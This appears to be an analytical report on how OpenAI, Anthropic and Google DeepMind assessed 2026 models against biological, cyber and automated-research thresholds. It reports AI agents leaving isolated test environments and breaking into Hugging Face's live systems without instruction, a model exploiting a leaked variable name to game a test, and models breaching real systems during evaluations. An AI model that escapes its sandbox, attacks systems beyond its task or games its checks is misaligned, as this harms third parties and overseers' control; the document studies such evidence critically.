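| How well variants of a virus shell will package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria and its host will mutate (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The three scores use different scales, so the distances are not comparable. The first score measures how closely the model's ranking of the variants matches the true ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. The second is roughly the share of the variation in the experimental results that the model predicted. The third is a composite.

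The fourth depends on how much probability the model gave to the mutations that appeared. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a gap of 3.18 means Astra typically gave them about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the threshold. Astra came much closer to the threshold on the virus shells, where it scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529).

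OpenAI set its thresholds for the last three tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also used a simple statistical baseline for the mutation test, and it relied on guidance from internal and outside experts for the virus shells. OpenAI says the last three thresholds were difficult to set. It describes all four as preliminary and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods.

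Asking experts is reasonable when no model is known to be dangerous. But nobody has observed how a prediction score translates into help with a weapon, so an expert who names 0.60 is guessing. The survey would be more useful if OpenAI published the spread of answers. Astra's score of 0.40 would be well short if most of the 14 experts chose a figure between 0.55 and 0.65, but it would be a reason for alarm if a third of them chose 0.40 or less.

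OpenAI also concedes that the tests do not closely resemble the dangerous work. The mutation test involves viruses that cannot infect people, and the coronavirus experiment introduced no new mutations. The human-protein test is narrower than an open-ended design problem, which OpenAI considers an advantage, by the same reasoning as the padlock test. That reasoning works only if someone designing a biological weapon would need to predict well.

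I doubt that Astra would need to reach 0.600 to be useful to an expert with a laboratory. OpenAI tests prediction because good predictions reduce trial and error in the laboratory. Such an expert can test many candidates, so even a mediocre predictor could save months. On the virus shells, Astra scored nearly twice the 0.288 of a simple open-weight protein model.

The tests also leave out other parts of the threshold. OpenAI lists both creative ideas and design as bottlenecks, but in all four tests the model makes predictions about a system that someone else chose. None of the tests pairs the model with an expert, even though the threshold is partly about helping experts. Astra also had only an ordinary processor for the virus-shell test, and a well-funded team could give it far more computing power. Four failures are better evidence than one, but the tests probably share some flaws because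 they have the same basic format.

### A score that fell to zero

A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as with the retired protein-binding test. The model saw five similar proteins and had to identify which would attach to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, against an indicative threshold of 30%.

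A model that picked one of the five proteins at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra is very unlikely to have scored zero across hundreds of problems if it named one protein each time. It probably named none or several, or failed in some way unrelated to biochemistry.

When OpenAI read the records, it found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the hidden number of correct answers. A variable name in the test's software included the phrase "single_true". A model that noticed this could raise its score by guessing once per problem, without understanding proteins any better.

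A leak like this inflates scores, so on its own it would make the test more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. The score of 0.0% is more worrying, because it looks like the strongest possible evidence that a skill is absent. The nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra could generate workable protein designs within set limits of time and computing power, which no model it had previously tested had done. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that that model scored 85.1% at designing new proteins that attach to a target. Designing a protein and picking one from a list are different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to believe that a leading model of 2026 knows nothing about protein design.

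OpenAI retired a second test at the same time. In this test, models had to design DNA sequences that beat those from a free design program. Astra won 11.27% of the time and Sol won 13.7%, against a threshold of 90%. Another AI model judged the sequences by predicting how well each would work. OpenAI worried that a stronger model might learn to copy the judge's mistakes and score higher without designing better sequences. The replacements compare predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements, which is a clear improvement. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the old results along with their flaws, but before it found those flaws, it had used both tests to help decide whether models were below Critical.

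### What SecureBio found

SecureBio's tests are a useful check because SecureBio chooses its own methods. It tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's safety classifiers. OpenAI published the results, which are more mixed than four failures out of four.

| SecureBio test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on human pathogens | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Questions on highly specialised biology | 61.6% | 67.6% |
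| Rebuilding published biological AI tools (share of the published performance) | 83% | 69% |
| Getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | 72.8% | 72.6% |

Astra did slightly worse than Sol on some written questions but clearly better at rebuilding research tools, which requires long independent work. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on the DNA-screening test. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability, so they could not tell whether it would work in practice. None of OpenAI's four tests for the Critical threshold measures either skill.

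SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the biological ability of OpenAI's November model, not a large jump. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts, but it scored lower on two other sets of questions. When rebuilding research tools, a version without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, so it beat the original on some tasks.

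SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test when the separate safety classifiers were off. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio had gained access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later.

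Every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so OpenAI's customers would not have noticed the problem. An outside group using its own test found it within days. Although this case is about safeguards, new tests by other people are also the easiest way to find a capability that a developer's chosen proxies leave out.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

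Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help a beginner make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It still tries to rule out CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Its confidence has been falling. In May 2025, Anthropic found Opus 4 "still far" from ASL-4, its higher threshold at the time. For Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic called the same kind of finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

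The threshold has also changed. In 2025, the concern behind ASL-4 was a model that could substantially uplift a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic recorded a change to its novel-weapons threshold in August 2026, and the next month it described CB-2 as the point at which a model functionally replaces rare expert talent. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording, that judgement might have been enough to put the model over the threshold.

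Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the old wording was preliminary, and the new wording, about replacing a scarce expert, may well better describe what holds back a new weapon. But "below the threshold" doesn't mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2025. The finding also matters less to ordinary users than it once did. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked.

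An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this September 2026 model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Most of it came from human experts who judged the model's ideas and advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. A group that small could miss questions a skilled attacker would ask, which weakens a negative finding.

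The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation on one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, and told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. AISI's cyber scores were still rising at a token limit 50 times higher. Extra computing time may help less in biology than in hacking, but Anthropic could find out by rerunning the test with a higher limit.

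The reviewers' strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological finding, although it had let outsiders test a version of the model for other risks. An outside assessment is more valuable when a company relies on subjective judgements and admits to some uncertainty.

Anthropic's latest finding is about Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,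 and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

These results support the finding, but the participants' opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. The laboratory trial showed this when people without models grew more confident that models would have helped them. The teams also had operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. METR would class such failures as spurious if they were fixable, and Anthropic would then need to repeat the exercise before treating the low feasibility scores as evidence of a limit on the model.

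Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. He doubts that this method would identify in advance a model that will cross it, because each release improves a little on the last and someone may suddenly find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He also wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If the company named a feasibility score, such as 6 out of 10, before testing its next model, outsiders could at least check whether the company kept to that score.

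## Why could OpenAI not rule out critical cyber capability in 2026?

Biological tests need harmless stand-ins, but a cybersecurity tester can let a model attack real software on machines the tester owns. Because this is closer to the real danger, a failure should be better evidence that the model lacks a skill than a failure on a biological test. In the summer of 2026, however, two teams tested the same OpenAI model on real software and reached different conclusions about whether it could defeat well-defended systems.

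OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two parts, and a model reaches it by meeting either one:

- The model can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
- The model can devise new strategies for cyberattacks and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

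A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. A hardened system has extra defences, so an attacker usually has to get past several barriers. The lower threshold, High, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The difference between High and Critical therefore depends largely on how well defended a target has to be, and OpenAI gives no measure of that.

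### How OpenAI cleared GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) rated the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. To rule out Critical capability, OpenAI used a test called VulnLMP, in which the model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software and can pursue many leads at once. Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control over some programs, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. OpenAI also ruled out Critical capability for two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse than Sol on easier tests.

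This was a fairly strong negative finding because the targets were real, the runs were long, and OpenAI described partial progress as well as the final failure. In its launch announcement, OpenAI limited the finding to "the conditions tested" and conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

But the margin was small. Sol had gained control over one flaw that the previous model, GPT-5.5, could use only to crash a program. Sol lacked skill at turning flaws into attacks, but OpenAI also trained a version of Sol to be better at this. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces that version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved security work. The result for Sol does not cover GPT-5.6-Cyber unless OpenAI repeated the test on it.

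Outside testers had found similar limits. AISI reported that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that its tests of the model turned up zero-days as well as "clear limitations against hardened targets".

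### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with stronger training against harmful requests, monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber skills.

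OpenAI paused some of its work during these weeks, partly because of a separate incident in July, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks. On August 7 it also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, while work that met them continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused parts of its AI development over safety until then.

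### Why the benchmarks could not settle it

OpenAI's older tests were of little use by the time it tested Astra. It retired two sets of hacking tasks that it had used for the High threshold because models were already scoring near the maximum. It also replaced VulnLMP, the test behind Sol's negative finding, with other benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra's system card includes neither a VulnLMP result for Astra nor a result for Sol on the new expert-led tests, so readers can't compare the two models on the evidence that mattered most for the Critical threshold.

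They can compare them on other benchmarks. Some of the scores below come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that tabulates OpenAI's results.

| Benchmark | Task | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | The same, with 20 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
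| ExploitGym | Build attacks from 869 known flaws in many programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks because the flaws were public. Its training data could have included descriptions of them and ways to exploit them, a problem testers call contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but took control of the program using a different published flaw that it recalled. It still received full credit because the benchmark awards it for taking control, whichever flaw is used.

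Because contamination raises scores, a low score on a contaminated test would be more reassuring than the same score on a clean one. But a high score on a contaminated test doesn't show whether the model can deal with flaws nobody has written about, as the Critical threshold requires.

OpenAI therefore built the refreshed version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The drop from 100% to 39.0% does not measure how much contamination had inflated the original score. The original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new results by how often the model took full control. The new flaws may also be harder. But Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws and 3.4 times as high on the new ones, so memory alone is unlikely to explain its lead. During the refreshed test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws,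 which it couldn't have read about in training.

Both versions still give the model a flaw to start from, so testers had to let Astra try attacking a hardened system from scratch to find out whether it could.

### Two teams and one model

Irregular tested Astra on real phones and software, including databases and browsers. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which every model gets the same objective and starting position, but no hint about where to look. The testers plant no flaws, so nobody knows in advance whether a way in exists.

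Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included serious zero-days. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the highest category, Elite, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra took control of a browser process, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the attack alone would not have compromised an ordinary user's computer.

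OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded 12 hours later. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

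| | Irregular | OpenAI's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on real software and devices, seven of them Elite | Widely used hardened software, including a browser and an operating system |
| Starting information | Set separately for each challenge, with no hint about where to look | Source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools |
| Internet access | None | Yes |
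| Effort | A fixed budget of time or tokens for each challenge | Up to 64 subagents, for 41 hours on the browser and up to 12 on the operating system |
| Hardened targets | No successful attack on a fully hardened target | Working attacks on both |

The difference in effort could explain much of the contrast. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, they would have spent 2,624 agent-hours on the browser. A tester who stopped at 30 hours would have recorded a failure against the public release. Irregular doesn't publish the budget it gave Astra, but AISI's earlier work showed that success on cyber tasks keeps rising well beyond the usual budget limits.

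The model's access may matter as much. Astra had the source code for both of OpenAI's targets and could search the web. In some of Irregular's phone challenges, the model can only send the phone a message.

The targets may also have differed in difficulty. OpenAI is withholding their names and configurations because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular would call them "fully hardened". These details can matter a lot. With less careful checking, OpenAI would have reported the first version of the browser attack as a success, even though it targeted a browser that was easier to attack than the one people use.

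The different results could also be due to chance, even if both teams were measuring the same ability. OpenAI mentions "several" long evaluations and describes two successes, but does not say how many targets Astra failed to break. If Astra could break one hardened target in ten, it would have about a 48% chance of failing all seven Elite challenges. Under the bound given earlier, seven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 35%.

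The larger effort and the source code seem the most likely explanations, but OpenAI changed too many conditions at once to separate their effects. The next step should be to run Astra on Irregular's seven Elite challenges with OpenAI's budget and tools. If Astra still failed, the targets would probably explain the difference.

### What Irregular's result would have suggested alone

Someone who read only Irregular's report could reasonably have concluded that Astra was much better than Sol but still below Critical. Both parts of the definition of Critical require success against hardened targets, and Irregular saw none. It had described similar limits in Sol, which OpenAI rated below Critical.

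Irregular did not draw that conclusion, and warned that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But a developer that wanted to clear the model could have accurately quoted Irregular's finding as an independent tester's result from 226 challenges on real software. The finding did not show what the model could do with more time and help.

Irregular's results gave reason for caution even before OpenAI reported its own tests. Irregular assigns difficulty categories before any model attempts the challenges, and Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard but only 30% of those rated Medium. The categories evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so failing the Elite challenges doesn't establish a clear upper limit on Astra's capability.

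Sol's score also changed, from 5% of Hard challenges solved in Irregular's first report to 17% in the version used for Astra. Irregular warns against comparing results from different versions, because software changes and once-secret flaws become public. Sol may not have improved, but the same warning applies to using an old failure as evidence of safety.

OpenAI's positive finding also required judgement. The definition calls for exploits in "many" systems, but the company describes only two successful attacks on hardened targets in any detail. On a strict reading, Astra may not have fully met the first part of the definition. The two attacks still proved that it could defeat at least some hardened software, however many of its other attempts failed.

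### Did Sol's rating survive the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but agents got onto the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems from July 11 to 13. Sol's system card is dated July 9, two days before the break-in started.

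OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the unreleased model, a research prototype of about Sol's scale, had driven most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Astra took no part in the attack.

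Sol had a High rating. OpenAI's July statement gives no rating for the research prototype, and on September 1 the company called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. OpenAI had therefore not given the Critical designation to the model most responsible for the break-in.

The attack comes close to meeting the second part of the Critical definition. The agents had been asked to solve test problems, but without being told to attack anyone, they chose Hugging Face as a target, worked out a strategy and carried it out. They used previously unknown flaws at both companies, and passwords and other credentials that people had accidentally made public. The main uncertainty is whether the systems they broke into count as hardened. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", but it may still have been easier to attack than a modern browser. The first part of the definition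 fits less well, because two or three compromised organisations are hardly "many" critical systems.

Another objection is that many agents carried out the attack together, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns what "the model" can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, and that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But OpenAI allowed Astra up to 64 subagents in its own tests, so it can't consistently exclude all cooperation between copies. An attacker could also run many copies.

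There is a good case that the research prototype met the second part of the definition during the break-in. The case that Sol met it is much weaker, because Sol's known contribution was mainly to repeat and extend other agents' work. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* again rated a new version of Sol High, but the break-in weakened the argument for that rating because it involved a kind of attack that VulnLMP did not cover. VulnLMP had tested Sol on individual programs with their source code available, while the agents at Hugging Face pooled their discoveries to attack a live service without its source code. OpenAI could test the rating directly by rebuilding the same conditions in an isolated copy and running only Sol agents.

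The agents were also failing their assigned test during much of the attack. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate, and METR found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. Judged only by their legitimate scores, the models could not exploit the assigned software, yet they were breaking into the systems around it.

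OpenAI had earlier warnings too. By June 26, agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service. The next day, staff traced suspicious network activity to the ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. These signals were also evidence about capability, almost two weeks before the date on Sol's system card. A developer that wants to rule out hacking skills should therefore check what a model did during its failed attempts, including anything outside the task.

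### Anthropic's approach without a cyber threshold

Anthropic could not have made an announcement like OpenAI's under its current policy, because the table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks. A model that attacked systems on its own might raise concerns under the sabotage threshold, but the policy has no separate threshold for a model that helps a criminal break into a company. Anthropic can still test and report a model's cyber skills, but it doesn't have to decide whether they have crossed a threshold.

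It relies instead on safeguards and controlled access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies have released models to selected partners first. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It is also working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the benchmark will measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, not just whether one exists.

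This approach makes sense for a company whose models have saturated its cyber tests, since further low-level tests would not justify removing protections. But it makes safety depend on whether the guardrails work, including during development, when testers often turn some of them off. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. A cyber threshold would have required Anthropic to say whether those breaches changed its judgement of what its models could do, though it would not have prevented them by itself.

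## How is automated AI research ruled out once models pass the tests?

Once a model passes a test, its developer can no longer use that test to rule out the dangerous capability. The model may still be below the threshold, because most of these tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so passing them doesn't show that the model can do it.

When models pass a test, developers can try a harder one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could move from exercises built on known flaws to testing models on a real browser. AI research is harder to test this way because the thresholds concern what research teams achieve over months, and a test that long would probably finish after the company had built its next model. Developers have therefore turned to indirect evidence, including their employees' opinions, estimates of productivity and measurements of how fast AI is improving.

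### What counts as automated research

| Policy | Threshold | What a model must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (replaced) | Entry-level researcher | Fully automate the work of a junior researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or plausibly be the reason that AI progress has doubled in pace |
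| OpenAI version 2 | High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI version 2 | Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or deliver a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | Acceleration | Have already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
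| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | Automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

Anthropic's current test is much harder to meet than its old threshold. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would have crossed the old threshold, but to meet the current test it would have to replace the whole research staff. Anthropic chose AI research as its test case for automated research in general, which also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. It believes AI research probably suits the models' strengths and is easier to assess.

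### Sixteen members of staff

Version 2.2 was still in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the company needed an affirmative case that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

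The 16 survey respondents were asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. In the final count, none said it could, but five had at first answered that the model could already do the job or might well be able to within the three months. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had a different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

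Anthropic had a fair reason to check those answers, but it appears to have checked only the ones that pointed towards danger. Some of the other 11 employees may have misunderstood the question too. It would have been better to clarify the question and ask all 16 again, without telling them how anyone had answered.

Even a unanimous first round would have been weak evidence. By the earlier formula for zero successes, 0 out of 16 is consistent with up to about 17% of similar employees believing that the model could do the job. The survey also measures employees' beliefs, and most employees could be wrong. Still, people who use a model every day see failures that short tests miss, and the question allowed for three months of better elicitation. Anthropic could make such surveys more useful by recording each person's forecast as a probability and checking it three months later.

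In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the reliance on a staff survey. He agreed with releasing the model under the existing protections and considered other companies' systems worse, but thought the process behind the decision had broken down. He predicted that the process would not reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

METR's review also points out how much Anthropic inferred from the survey. Anthropic argued that because the model could not easily replace junior AI researchers, there was very little risk of it automating any kind of research. That follows only if models are at least as good at AI research as at the other fields that matter, which Anthropic considers likely but has not shown.

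### From productivity to progress

Anthropic has also asked its researchers how much more work they get done with a model. Seven researchers tried early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the six who gave numbers estimated gains of 15% to 100%, with a median of 25%. For Opus 4.6, the estimates ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work as without a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in the spring of 2026, the figure was about four times as much work as without a model.

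These figures are imprecise because they come from small groups. Four of the seven people in the Sonnet survey credited most of their gain to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than to the newer model. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below its threshold. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The main argument was that a fourfold gain in productivity does not double the pace of AI progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

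The threshold is harder to reach than "double" suggests, because it counts progress from both computing power and training methods. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a rise of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient, which takes three triplings in a year instead of one. Research on methods would therefore have to go three times as fast.

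Whether a fourfold gain in productivity is enough depends on how quickly the returns diminish:

| If the pace of research on methods | A fourfold productivity gain makes total progress | The threshold requires a productivity gain of |
|---|---|---|
| rises in step with productivity | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times |
| rises with the square root of productivity | 1.5 times as fast | 9 times |

The same estimate from staff could therefore put a model on either side of the threshold. Diminishing returns are plausible, since researchers must wait for computing time and some of their extra ideas will duplicate one another. But the result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured that in a company where AI does much of the work.

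Anthropic also requires that progress be double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This is a good safeguard against a baseline that gradually rises. If the company compared each year only with the one before, progress could speed up by 30% a year for a decade without appearing to double. The company needs only to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, which is also cautious, because more staff or chips could produce the same trend.

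The other way to cross the threshold, replacing the entire research staff, has a cutoff at five times the cost, so a model that could do all the work at 15 times the cost would fall below the threshold. But costs can drop quickly. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much per solved hacking task as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released the two models two months apart. A drop of that size would take the research model from 15 times the cost to about five.

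In July 2026 Anthropic applied both tests to Claude Opus 5. It found that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. It judged the model's research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, so if the finding on Mythos 5 is wrong, the finding on Opus 5 is probably wrong too.

This finding sounds more confident than the one in February, and much of the difference comes from the threshold. In February, Anthropic struggled to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace one junior researcher. Five months later, it had to show only that a newer model could not replace all its researchers, including the most senior. Both findings may be correct, but the firmer wording is not evidence that Anthropic's tests had improved.

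### A negative finding that lasted 75 days

When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still had a test that the model did not pass. OpenAI used five evaluations, all introduced with the previous model. It had dropped one older test because models were close to saturating it, and another because it contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

| Test | Task | What it leaves out |
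|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took researchers hours or days | Deciding which experiments are worth running |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Problems without a clear measure of success |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one chip | Planning and running a full-scale training run |
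| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve small open models within five hours | Gains beyond the reference version, since the score stops there |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Research questions that nobody has yet turned into a competition |

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of 41 bugs, which OpenAI reported was below its indicative threshold for High. The threshold must therefore be at least 33 bugs, so Astra missed it by between one and nine. With only 41 bugs, chance could also have affected the score. If the bugs in the test are a fair sample of those OpenAI's researchers meet, a score of 32 is consistent with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%.

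OpenAI considers debugging a likely early sign of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information without building anything new. By that reasoning, a model should do well at debugging before it does well at research as a whole, and a low debugging score would be good evidence that it is below the threshold. But 78% isn't a low score, especially on bugs that took experienced researchers up to several days.

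That same month, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The announcement doesn't contradict Astra's rating, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But a company with such a system was probably close to High, and it would have been reasonable to treat the debugging result as a near miss.

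On November 17, 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High threshold from those it included only for information. This makes the basis for a rating easier to follow, because a developer cannot later choose whichever test gives the more convenient result. Mowshowitz found the new rating unsurprising and praised OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging".

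OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model rated High that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. This possibility matters more for automated research than for weapons, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research long before customers have access to it.

### Google DeepMind's own speed as evidence

Google DeepMind does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own success or failure in speeding up research, along with its test results, as evidence of how close a model is to the critical levels.

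This is a good answer to weak elicitation. A tester might spend two weeks looking for the best prompts and tools, while the company's researchers have strong reasons to look for them all year. If thousands of well-equipped people have tried to speed up their work with a model and barely succeeded, an outsider with a stolen copy will probably do no better. Daily research is also the dangerous activity, so the company doesn't need a proxy task.

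The argument is weaker for a new model. Researchers need time to learn what it can do and to build tools around it, but the company has to assess it before the first external release. Progress may be slow in the first few weeks only because people are still using the new model like the old one.

Companies that put in equal effort may also get different results. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a competitor that organised its whole research process around AI might gain far more from the same model. A shortage of computing power could hide a model's ability as well. If every experiment at Google had to wait a week for chips, a model that wrote the code in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up the company's research, but it could greatly help a rival with chips to spare.

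### What each kind of evidence can miss

| Evidence | Why it could miss a dangerous model | Why it could raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores | The tasks are short and have clear goals | The model may exploit a flaw in the scoring |
| Staff surveys | Employees judge the model with today's tools and habits | A new model can impress people before they find its faults |
| Productivity estimates | An average can hide a few people whose work the model has almost taken over | People may count extra work that nobody needed |
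| Progress trends | A speed-up is visible only after it has started | More chips or more staff can also speed up progress |

These kinds of evidence are mostly wrong in different ways, so developers can use one to check another. Employees might report in a survey that a model with high task scores cannot choose a sensible experiment. The trend in model capabilities could show that employees who feel four times as productive are not producing better models any faster.

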